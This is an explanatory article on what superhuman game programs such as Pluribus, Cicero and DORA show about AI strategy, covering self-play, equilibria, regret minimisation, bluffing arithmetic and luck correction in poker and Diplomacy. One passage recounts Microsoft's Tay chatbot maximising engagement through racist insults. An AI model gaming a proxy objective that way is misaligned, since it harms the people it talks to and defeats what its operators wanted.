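# What superhuman game-playing programs show about AI strategy in the real world: poker, Diplomacy and contests without a scoring rule

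## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence since the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing against itself. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the strongest Go players in 2016. Chess and Go players see the whole board, but poker players hide their cards, Stratego players hide the identity of their pieces, and Diplomacy players hide what they plan to do next. Programs have since done well at these games too. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, Cicero outscored most of the people it negotiated with at Diplomacy in 2022, and Ataraxos beat the best human Stratego player in 2025.

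Bluffing, bargaining and guessing at a rival's plans are also a good part of war, business and politics, which raises the question of whether AI could outplay the best human strategists there too. One reason for doubt is that a model that learns by copying people may end up no better than they are. The strongest game programs got past that limit by playing against themselves, but they relied on features of games that real conflicts may lack. Researchers also disagree about how far it is possible to surpass the best human strategists.

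### Learning from people

An imitation model is trained only to predict what humans did in recorded games, not to win. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), imitation learning does not generally aim to outperform the expert being copied. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on AI safety, goes further and states that there is no reason to believe pure imitation would make a model better than the people it imitates.

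Models can sometimes exceed this ceiling. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on human games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, played at about 1500.

The explanation is that the model can act as a vote among the players it learned from. A model that chooses each move as often as those players do will score their average, which cannot exceed the score of the best of them. But the experimenters can also make the model choose, almost every time, the move it rates most probable. Weak players blunder in different places, so the most common move in a position is often sound. However, the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500, which Zhang and colleagues connect with a lack of diversity in its data. Choosing the most probable move also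 works only when a fair number of the players already make the right one.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and describe two other ways a model can surpass its sources: skill selection and skill generalization. Their experiments used simulated experts and a graph of facts, with no opponent, so the results are only indirect evidence about strategy.

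Go offers a direct comparison at a much higher level of play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the game without seeing any human play. The researchers also trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. The limit applies to programs that learn only from human games, since a program can start from those games and still surpass the best human players. AlphaGo Master, a sister program that did use human data, beat leading professionals 60–0 online before losing to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

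### Self-play and what it needs

Self-play is training in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaGo Zero started with a neural network whose settings were random. Given a position, the network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A value function is an estimate of this kind, learned from experience, that predicts how well a player will finally score from a given position. Before each move, the program also ran a decision-time search, which is extra calculation about the current position during play. AlphaGo Zero's search simulated 1,600 lines of play and usually found better moves than the network alone. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network made the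 next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The search still mattered after training. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 with search and only 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

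This procedure needs a scoring rule, the part of a game's rules that determines who won and by how much without anyone's judgement. It also needs a simulator, a program that can play out the consequences of any move quickly, correctly and with little computation, as many times as needed. Even if each of those 4.9 million games had lasted a single move, the searches would have required nearly eight billion simulated lines of play, and nobody can repeat a real war or merger that many times.

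Wars and mergers are open-world contests, meaning real conflicts or competitions with no complete list of moves, no agreed score and no exact simulator. The difficulty was already familiar in 2018, when Quanta Magazine published *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World*. In it Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, observed that all the famous results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Scores are also a problem, because a number that only stands in for what somebody wants can go up while the thing they wanted gets worse. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose objective was to engage people. Racist insults engaged them very well, and Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day.

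The same article shows how quickly a forecast about AI can become outdated. It described top-level play in StarCraft II, a video game of war, as beyond AI for the time being. Within about a year and a half, *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) noted that a program had beaten top humans at the game. But StarCraft II has a scoring rule and a simulator, so this result doesn't affect the argument about open-world contests.

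### Why an equilibrium is safe between two players

A program that beats its own copies may not do well against other opponents, depending on the kind of game. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the others lose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

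In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random with probability one third. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, rock averages zero against a player who does this, because it wins, loses and ties equally often. The same is true of paper and scissors, and so of any mixture or pattern of the three. Nobody can beat the random player on average, but the random player cannot come out ahead on average either, even against someone who always plays rock.

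Always playing paper against an opponent who always plays rock would win every round until the opponent noticed and switched to scissors. Exploitability measures this risk as the amount a strategy loses, on average, to an opponent who knows it and plays the best reply. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 per round. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, since an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Choosing each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

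The guarantee extends to every two-player zero-sum game that gives neither side a built-in advantage, or in which the players take turns in the better seat. At an equilibrium, my opponent is already making the best possible reply to my strategy. Since they gain exactly what I lose, no other reply can make me lose more than I do at the equilibrium, which in a fair game is nothing.

In games more complex than rock-paper-scissors, safe play also tends to win. Poker players can make many real mistakes, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand, and Brown and Sandholm point out that an equilibrium strategy profits whenever the opponent makes one. Some self-play methods are known to approach an equilibrium in these two-player games, which gives training a definite target. Other methods have no such guarantee. People learned to beat the StarCraft II program and a similar one for Dota 2 after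 gaining experience against them, and Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because the programs were trained without that guarantee.

### Why the guarantee fails with three

The Lemonade Stand game shows what a third player changes. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes an island with twelve places for a stand, arranged like the numbers on a clock. Three sellers choose places at the same time, and customers walk to the nearest stand. If all three places are different, each seller earns, in dollars, the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next one anticlockwise. The three sellers' earnings always total $24, so one can gain only if another loses.

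With Candy at 2 o'clock, Bob at 6 and Alice at 10, each earns $8 and none can do better by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium. Now Alice moves to 1 o'clock. She still earns $8, but Candy drops to $5 and Bob rises to $11. With only two players, a move that gained Alice nothing could not have hurt Candy. If Bob then moves to 3 o'clock, Candy is left between them and earns $2, while Alice and Bob earn $11 each. So although no player can gain by leaving an equilibrium alone, two players who change strategy together sometimes can.

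The sellers may also fail to reach an equilibrium even if they all want one, because there are several. The stands could equally well be at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, or at 1, 5 and 9. Suppose Alice works out the arrangement 12-4-8 and takes 12, Bob works out 1-5-9 and takes 1, and Candy works out 2-6-10 and takes 2. Each has correctly worked out an equilibrium, but their stands end up side by side, and Bob earns $2. On a continuous ring, the version Brown and Sandholm use, there are infinitely many evenly spaced arrangements. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) finds many equilibria in the twelve-place game, where the spacing does not have to be even. With stands at 12, 3 and 6, for example, nobody gains by moving alone, yet the seller at 3 earns $6 and the others $9. This mismatch cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because strategies taken from different equilibria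 still form an equilibrium when put together.

So a seller can't decide where to stand by calculation alone, because the best position depends on what the others will do and whether one of them will settle into a partnership. Zinkevich and colleagues ran two tournaments, in 2009 and 2010, in which programs from nine teams played the game over 100 rounds. In trials beforehand, a program that never moved had beaten several sophisticated ones, presumably because the others could rely on it. The simplest partnership was for two sellers to stand on opposite sides of the island, which limits the third to $6. Random play would produce such a pair in about 23% of rounds, but the entrants produced one in 67.6% of rounds in the first tournament and 96.7% in the second. Programs can evidently learn to find partners, at least among other programs and with only twelve moves to choose from.

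Finding an equilibrium also gets harder. No fast general method is known for two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game can be turned into one by adding a dummy player whose payoff brings the total to zero. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal for six-player poker and aimed to beat strong professionals instead.

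### The rules of hold'em and Diplomacy

In Texas hold'em each player receives two private cards, and then five shared cards are dealt face up in three stages, first three together, then one, then another. There are four rounds of betting, one before the shared cards and one after each stage. A player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise it. The best five-card hand wins the pot, unless all but one player has folded, in which case the remaining player wins without showing their cards. In no-limit games a player may bet any amount up to everything they have on the table. Before the deal two players put in forced bets, called the small blind and the big blind, and results are usually measured in big blinds. A win rate in bb/100 is the number of big blinds won per hundred hands, so 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand equals 1 bb/100. The private cards are hidden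 information, meaning facts that one player knows and another does not. If a player bets only with the best hands, opponents soon learn to fold, so good play includes betting with some weak hands too, in the right proportion. The hidden information is limited, because a player who has seen only their own two cards knows that an opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs.

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers of 1901 on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres that let their owner keep armies and fleets. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs, where any promises they make are not binding, and then all submit their orders at once. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's, and a fleet can carry an army across water. Equal force usually produces a standoff, so a player without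 allies makes little progress. If no one reaches 18 centres, tournaments score the game by a formula. In Cicero's games, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centres, so ten centres earned four times as much as five. This version of the game is called full-press Diplomacy, and no-press Diplomacy is the same game without messages between players.

Every Diplomacy player can see the whole board. The hidden information is in other players' conversations and intentions, which, unlike poker hands, don't come from a fixed set of possibilities. The players' shares always add up to 100%, but two players can still gain together at the others' expense, and most of the game involves chances to cooperate. In 2022 Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggested in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play from scratch may have sufficed for six-player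 poker because poker gives players few such chances.

### What level the programs reached

"Superhuman" here means better than the best people. Brown and Sandholm claim this for Pluribus at six-player no-limit hold'em, based on matches against elite professionals. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a "vastly superhuman" level at Stratego, a two-player game with no negotiation, after training that cost a few thousand dollars.

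Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's play in full-press Diplomacy as human-level, which is a smaller claim than superhuman. In an online league, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

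## Pluribus: beating professionals at six-player poker

Poker programs caught up with professionals one version of the game at a time. In two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, Polaris beat professionals in 2008, and by 2015 Cepheus had essentially solved the game. Two-player no-limit hold'em is far larger, with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points compared with about 10¹⁴ in the limit game, and Claudico lost to a team of professionals at it in 2015. Two programs then overtook professionals within a few months of each other. Researchers in Alberta and Prague tested DeepStack in late 2016, and Brown and Sandholm's Libratus beat four specialists in January 2017. Brown and Sandholm followed in 2019 with Pluribus, which plays against five opponents instead of one.

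### Learning from regret

All of these winning programs use counterfactual regret minimisation or a closely related method. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, which is based on a simple rule called regret matching. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains this rule with rock-paper-scissors.

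If you play rock and your opponent plays paper, you lose 1. Paper would have tied, for 0, and scissors would have won 1. The regret for an option is what it would have earned minus what you actually earned, which gives 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching sets the probability of each option in proportion to its regret. The regrets add up to 3, so in the next round you play rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If you then draw scissors and your opponent plays rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. Adding these to the old regrets gives totals of 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. An option whose total is zero or less gets no probability until its total rises above zero, unless no option has a positive total, in which case you choose among them at random.

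An opponent who knew this rule could work out your next mix and exploit it, but the rule works as a training method when two copies of a program use it against each other. Their mixes keep fluctuating, but each copy's average mix over time approaches the equilibrium of one third for each move. The same holds in every two-player zero-sum game. If neither player's average regret exceeds some small amount, neither could gain more than twice that amount by abandoning their average strategy.

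A poker hand is a sequence of decisions with hidden cards, so the program needs a separate list of regrets for every situation a player can tell apart by their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. In each round of Pluribus's training, the program simulates a hand with the current strategies of all six players. It then goes back through one player's decisions and calculates how much more or less each alternative would have earned, which is possible because all six strategies are its own. It adds these differences to the regrets and resets the probabilities by regret matching.

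The word "counterfactual" refers to how the regrets are weighted. The original algorithm weights the regret in each situation by how likely the cards and the other players' choices were to lead there, ignoring how likely the player's own choices were to do so. If the player's own choices counted, a player who had stopped entering a situation would never correct their play in it.

Neller and Lanctot use Kuhn poker as their card example because it is small enough to show a bluff emerging. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of three, numbered 1 to 3. The first player may pass or bet one more chip. After a bet, the opponent either folds or calls. After a pass, the opponent may also pass or bet. If both players pass, the higher card wins. If the opponent bets, the first player must fold or call.

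At the start of training, both players choose at random. Suppose the first player holds the 1, which can never win if the players compare cards. A bet gains 1 chip if the opponent folds and loses 2 if they call, an average of −0.5. A pass loses 1 chip if the opponent also passes. If the opponent bets, a pass loses 1.5 chips on average, because the first player, choosing at random, calls half the time. Passing therefore averages −1.25, and the random mix of betting and passing averages −0.875. Betting has a regret of +0.375 and passing one of −0.375, so in the next round the program bets every time it holds the 1. Once the opponent's strategy shifts towards calling, these bets lose more than passing would, and the program bluffs less often.

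Pluribus started from random play and used no human games. To save time, Brown and Sandholm gave less weight to the early, clumsy rounds of training and later skipped very bad moves in 95% of rounds. Training produced a precomputed strategy for the whole game, which they call the blueprint. Computing it took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time. Libratus had needed around 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

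The blueprint matched some conventional poker wisdom and contradicted some. Professionals think it is a mistake to enter a pot by just calling the big blind, except from the small blind's seat. Pluribus tried such calls early in training and gradually dropped them. Professionals also advise against "donk betting", which means calling at the end of one betting round and then betting first in the next, but Pluribus does it far more often than they do.

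### Shrinking the game

No-limit hold'em has too many situations for a program to store regrets for each one. The last betting round alone has about 2.4 billion strategically different combinations of private and shared cards. Programs therefore solve a smaller game that stands in for the real one, a step researchers call abstraction.

Pluribus groups similar hands together. For example, it may put a straight up to the nine and a straight up to the ten in one group and play them identically. The blueprint has 200 groups in each betting round after the first, so in the second round each group covers an average of 6,434 card situations. Pluribus also limits the bets it considers. Each player starts every hand with $10,000, and the rules allow any whole-dollar raise of $100 or more, but Pluribus considers only one to 14 sizes at a time. Brown and Sandholm chose the sizes by hand from those that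 earlier versions of the program had used often, so the training relied on some human judgement about poker even though it used no human games.

Lisý and Bowling (2016) showed in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that abstraction can leave serious weaknesses in two-player programs. Nobody can calculate a strategy's exact exploitability in a game this large, so they devised a test that gives a minimum. Their test program has full access to the strategy under examination. It starts with every pair of cards the opponent could hold and, after each of the opponent's actions, updates the probability of each pair using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. It then makes the bet with the best expected result, crudely assuming that nobody will bet again in that hand. A cleverer player could win more, so the test's winnings are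 only a lower limit on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs that grouped hands. With 97.5% confidence, each could lose more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 for a player who folds every hand. Two of the four had finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition, where every match among the top three programs had a margin of less than 24 thousandths per hand. Programs can thus be closely matched against each other and still lose heavily to an opponent who knows how they play.

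Most of these losses came from grouping hands, since the test program won almost as much when it used only bet sizes that the other programs had trained on. But a program that distinguished every hand and had trained with very few bet sizes still lost 2,403 thousandths of a big blind per hand when the test program bet other amounts.

Pluribus plays directly from its blueprint only in the first betting round, where it doesn't need to group hands. From the second round on, it calculates a more detailed strategy during play. It may still group hands when it looks ahead to later rounds, but never in the round it is playing. If an opponent bets an amount that isn't on its list, Pluribus adds that amount to its model and calculates again.

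### Looking ahead when cards are hidden

A chess program can look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of each position it reaches. This procedure fails when players have hidden information. One example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret, using a search that looks one move ahead. If the search assumes that the second player will use the equilibrium strategy, then all three choices are worth zero, and it could recommend rock every time. A real opponent would soon switch to paper. In such games a position has no fixed value, because its value depends on how often a player would enter it and with which hidden cards.

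Libratus avoided the problem by searching only late in a hand, when it could calculate all the way to the end. DeepStack changed the value function instead. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) describe in *DeepStack* a function that takes inputs including the probability of every hand each player might hold, and outputs a value for each of those hands. They trained it on 11 million random poker situations that they had first solved. DeepStack recalculates its strategy at every decision and does not group its own hands while it plays. Lisý and Bowling's test program lost to it by more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that DeepStack is safe, because the test can miss weaknesses. Against Lisý and Bowling's own program without card grouping, the test program lost 536 thousandths per hand when limited to the few bet sizes that program had trained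 on, although a perfect opponent limited to the same bets would have won 90.

Both solutions require an extremely large amount of computation with six players. Pluribus uses a method that needs less, which its makers extended from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018). Where the search stops, each player still in the hand chooses one of four strategies for the rest of it. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. For the folding version, the program multiplies every probability of folding by five and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30% in some situation, this version folds about 36%, calls 43% and raises 21%.

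The search treats the choice among the four strategies as one more move in the game and solves the resulting game by regret minimisation. If a plan had Pluribus bet only with strong hands, the simulated opponents would do best to choose the strategy that folds more. The strong hands would then win little, and the search would move towards a better-balanced plan. For two-player games, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* proves that the solution is part of an equilibrium if the opponent has enough strategies to choose from. No such proof covers six players, and the case for using just four strategies rests on their success in practice.

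Pluribus must also estimate which cards its opponents hold. An outside observer would begin with 1,326 equally likely pairs of cards for each player, and Pluribus updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule at the end of each betting round. It calculates the update as if opponents played as it would have in their place, which real people do not. In the supplement to their paper, Brown and Sandholm call this kind of search "unsafe" because it sometimes produces strategies that a skilful opponent could exploit badly. They reduced the danger by starting every search from the beginning of the current betting round and letting the simulated opponents change their earlier choices in that round. They preferred unsafe search to the safer methods because it tends to win more in actual matches and runs about four times as fast.

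Brown and Sandholm call the limit on search depth the most important improvement in Pluribus and estimate that it cut the computation and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. During play, the program ran on 28 processor cores. Each search took between one and 33 seconds. When six copies played each other, a hand took about 20 seconds, roughly half as long as professionals usually take.

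### Bluffing as arithmetic

Pluribus bluffs, sometimes for large amounts, though it has no model of anyone's nerves or character. How often a player should bluff can be calculated from what it costs to call. Suppose the pot holds 100 in the last betting round and a player bets 100. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance to win 200. An opponent who calls three times and is right once wins 200 and loses 100 twice, which breaks even, so one third of the bets should be bluffs.

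If fewer than one third of these bets are bluffs, the opponent can fold every middling hand, and the bettor's strong hands earn less. If more than one third are bluffs, the opponent profits by always calling. At exactly one third, the opponent gains nothing by folding those hands or by always calling. For a pot of P and a bet of B, the right share of bluffs is B/(P + 2B), which is one quarter for a half-pot bet, such as the one-chip bet into the two-chip pot of Kuhn poker. A bluff of 100 into a pot of 100 breaks even if it succeeds half the time, so the opponent has to call about half the time to keep bluffs from being profitable.

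These figures are exact only if no more cards will be dealt, a called bluff always loses and a strong hand always wins. Earlier in a hand, weak cards can still improve, and several opponents may still have to act. The same principle applies, but the calculations are too long for a person to do at the table.

To keep the right proportion of bluffs, a player has to consider the other hands they could have. Before each decision, Pluribus calculates what it would do with every possible hand, balances its strategy across all of them, and then acts on its actual cards. For example, if it would make a pot-sized final bet with 20 strong hands, it should make the same bet with about ten weak ones. Darren Elias, one of the professionals who played against it, thought this was its main strength. He told Carnegie Mellon University that people also try to mix their play at random, but "most people just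 can't" do it consistently.

John von Neumann, who founded game theory, said that real life consists of bluffing and of "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". Pluribus does not need to guess what a particular opponent is thinking. It represents opponents only as strategies that would profit from any imbalance in its own strategy.

### The matches

The two-player programs had won by wide margins. DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. However, only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands that Moravčík and colleagues had asked for, and the prizes were small. Libratus faced a harder test, playing 120,000 hands against four specialists in the two-player game, who competed for a prize pool of $200,000.

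Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two ways. In the first experiment, one copy played against five professionals at a time, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The professionals came from a rotating group of 13, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Each kept the same alias throughout, so the players could study one another's habits, and the researchers did not hide which player was Pluribus. The players had no time limit. They shared $50,000 and earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on their results, which gave them a reason to play well without risking their own money.

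After a correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high rate for six-player poker against such opponents. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such an average, was 25 thousandths. The p-value was 0.028, so a program that only broke even in the long run would do at least this well about 3% of the time.

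In the second experiment, one professional played against five copies of Pluribus. Elias and Chris Ferguson, a former winner of the World Series of Poker main event, each played 5,000 hands from home. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. The copies could not collude against the human, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are and does not adjust to them. The two professionals lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 and a p-value of 0.014. Elias lost 40 and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

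Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not part of the project, said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that similar techniques had worked fairly well with three players. It had not been clear that they would reach the highest professional level, and he called the result "a pretty big deal". Sandholm had not expected to see it in his lifetime.

### Taking luck out of the score

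Pluribus lost chips in the first experiment. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives its result before correction for luck as −70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88, which is a loss of 700 big blinds over 10,000 hands. The published win of 48 thousandths per hand therefore depends entirely on the correction, a method that Burch, Schmid and colleagues had developed for such matches and described in *AIVAT* (2016).

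Luck makes skill hard to measure in no-limit poker because a player can lose 100 big blinds in one hand, about 2,000 times the average gain that Pluribus's makers were trying to detect. Claudico's opponents beat it by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a huge margin, yet even after 80,000 hands the result was only borderline statistically significant.

AIVAT removes much of the luck by comparing each chance event with what could have happened instead. Suppose one in four of the possible next cards would make a player's position worth +60, and the others would make it worth −20, so the average is zero. If a good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 60 from the player's result for the hand. Otherwise, it adds 20. Over many hands these corrections average out to zero, since a quarter of 60 equals three quarters of 20. This remains true even if the estimates of +60 and −20 are wrong, as long as the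 probabilities are right. With bad estimates, AIVAT removes less of the luck but still does not favour either side.

The method applies the same correction to Pluribus's own random choices, because its makers can look up their probabilities. It also replaces the result of the hand Pluribus held with the average result over all the hands it could have held. This works because the opponents couldn't see its cards, so they would have acted the same way whichever hand it held. The method can't correct for the humans' decisions, because nobody has the probabilities for those. In the second experiment, Brown and Sandholm also replayed each hand with a copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and compared the two results.

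In Burch and colleagues' tests on two-player hold'em, AIVAT cut the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten. The reduction for Pluribus was similar. Lowering the standard error from 88 to 25 by playing more hands would have taken about 124,000 hands, or about five months at the pace of the experiment.

Researchers must fix the estimates before they see the hands. Kim and Sandholm used the Pluribus hands to show why. They let a computer adjust the estimates afterwards to make the results look as consistent as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to be winning more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other adjustments, they could "prove", seemingly beyond doubt, that any player had won and also that the same player had lost. Kim and Sandholm know of no study whose researchers adjusted the estimates after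 seeing the hands, and they state that the 2019 results were correct, though Sandholm was also an author of those results.

An outsider can't easily check the figure of 48, because the full correction requires Pluribus's own probabilities, which are not public. Without them, Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the cards. Their estimates ranged from −98 to −22, with standard errors of 75 or more, too imprecise to show whether Pluribus was winning or losing. The uncorrected −70 doesn't contradict the figure of 48 either, since the two are well within two standard errors of each other. The best independent support for the result is the second experiment, which also favoured Pluribus, using different hands and a different format.

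### How far the result reaches

A profit at a table of professionals shows that Pluribus was better than their average, but not that it was better than each of them. If Pluribus gains 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the other five lose about 10 each on average, and one of them may still be winning more than Pluribus. The individual results are too noisy to rule this out. The professional who played the most hands (9,121) gained an average of 142 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 86, after a weaker correction for luck. The second experiment is a more direct comparison, because a human as good as Pluribus would have broken even against five copies of it, but only two people took part. So there is good evidence that Pluribus was better than professionals as a group, and weaker evidence that it was better than the very best individual.

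Pluribus also never adapts its strategy to its opponents, so it will not take extra money from a player who folds too often. Brown and Sandholm accepted this because a program that shifts its play to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable itself, and because the known methods need too many hands to identify a player's weaknesses.

A fixed strategy also gives opponents time to look for its flaws. People eventually learned to beat the StarCraft II program, but 12 days of poker may have been too short for anyone to do the same to Pluribus. Few have had the chance since, because Brown and Sandholm withheld the code to protect online poker. However, two companies that Sandholm founded, one of which works on defence, hold licences to most of the code.

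With six players, regret minimisation no longer guarantees an equilibrium. Average regret still shrinks towards zero, so in the long run each copy of the program does about as well as the best single strategy would have done against the other copies. The method also eliminates moves that are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. But we can't predict from either property how well the program will do against people, who may play quite differently from the copies. Pluribus still beat them, which is an experimental finding that needs an explanation.

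Part of the explanation is probably poker's lack of chances to cooperate, which Bakhtin and colleagues pointed to. Good players fold most of their hands at the first decision, so a large pot usually comes down to two or three people, and the theory works best with two. In the Lemonade Stand game, two sellers could squeeze the third just by where they stood. Doing the equivalent in poker would be cheating, and Brown and Sandholm had asked the professionals not to collude. Pluribus had never played against such a partnership in training, and neither experiment tested it against one.

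## Diplomacy without messages: why self-play alone failed among people

Pluribus could win without anyone's help, but *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that Diplomacy's design forces players into alliances, even in the no-press version, where they can't send messages. Players can then signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's army to suggest an alliance.

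Self-play from scratch was enough for poker, but in no-press Diplomacy players need one another. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether self-play would still work there, using DORA, a program that learned without any human games. DORA beat some of the top-ranked people in the two-player version, but with seven players it got less than an even share of the score against the strongest earlier program, which had learned from human games.

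### DORA with two players

The two-player version sets France against Austria on the full map, with the usual rules. There is nobody to ally with, so the theory behind self-play applies. The main difficulty is the number of moves. Each unit has about 26 legal orders, so a player with 15 units has more than 10²¹ combinations to choose from.

DORA examines only a few of the possible combinations of orders. One neural network proposes combinations for each player, and a second estimates the value of a position to each player. On each turn, DORA keeps up to 50 proposals per player, looks one turn ahead and uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among them. It then draws its own orders from that equilibrium. Training moves the first network's proposals closer to the equilibrium's choices and the second network's estimates closer to each player's value under the equilibrium.

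DORA would miss any good move that the first network never proposed, so it also takes promising combinations, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at random, and adds the best changed version if it is a clear improvement. One game against a person showed the need for this step. The program, playing France, treated its advanced army as safe because only two of Austria's more than four million combinations of orders could crush it. People quickly found those two combinations, and the final version of DORA also finds them.

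Five people played 26 games against DORA after practicing against it as much as they wanted. The website webDiplomacy ranked them between 1st and 29th at this version of the game. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which wins only about a third of games between equally strong programs. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. Self-play has since produced a similar result in Generals.io, an online war game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that used no human games and ranked first on the public one-on-one ladder for two months.

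Although DORA was superhuman, its strategy was not close to an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program specifically to exploit it, and that program won 90.5% of its games against DORA.

### DORA with seven players

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA again from scratch. They tested it against programs such as SearchBot, which combines networks trained on human games with a one-turn search. In each game, a single copy of one program played against six copies of another. If the two were equally good, the single copy would average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%.

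| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

Weakness alone is unlikely to explain DORA's 11.0%. DORA may have been weaker because seven-player training needs more computation and the researchers used smaller networks for it, but a program that was simply weak would not have held SearchBot to 1.1% in the reverse match. The results between the two training runs are stronger evidence against that explanation. The two versions of DORA had the same design and differed only in their random starting point, yet each scored far below an even share among copies of the other. Their strategies were incompatible, like those of the lemonade sellers who had each worked out a different equilibrium.

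Another program started from networks trained on human games and continued learning through self-play. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. That was still well above an even share, but the extra self-play had made it worse at playing with programs that resembled people.

### Why self-play settles on the wrong convention

Suppose France and Germany each have an army next to a region that one enemy army defends. If one of them attacks and the other supports that exact move, they have two units against one and the attack succeeds. If both attack separately, or both offer support, the enemy keeps the region. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which France attacks and Germany supports and one with the roles reversed, because in each case neither country can gain by changing its order alone.

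If a program has learned the first arrangement but people use the second, their joint attack fails every time. Both armies attack when the program plays France, and both offer support when it plays Germany. Two players who chose at random would succeed half the time. If a game contained ten such choices, there would be 1,024 ways to settle them all, and nothing in the scoring rule would steer self-play toward the one that people use.

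Such an arrangement is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem with several possible solutions. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives the example of driving on the right, which lets drivers avoid collisions without knowing where the others are going. Driving on the left would work equally well, but only if all drivers did it.

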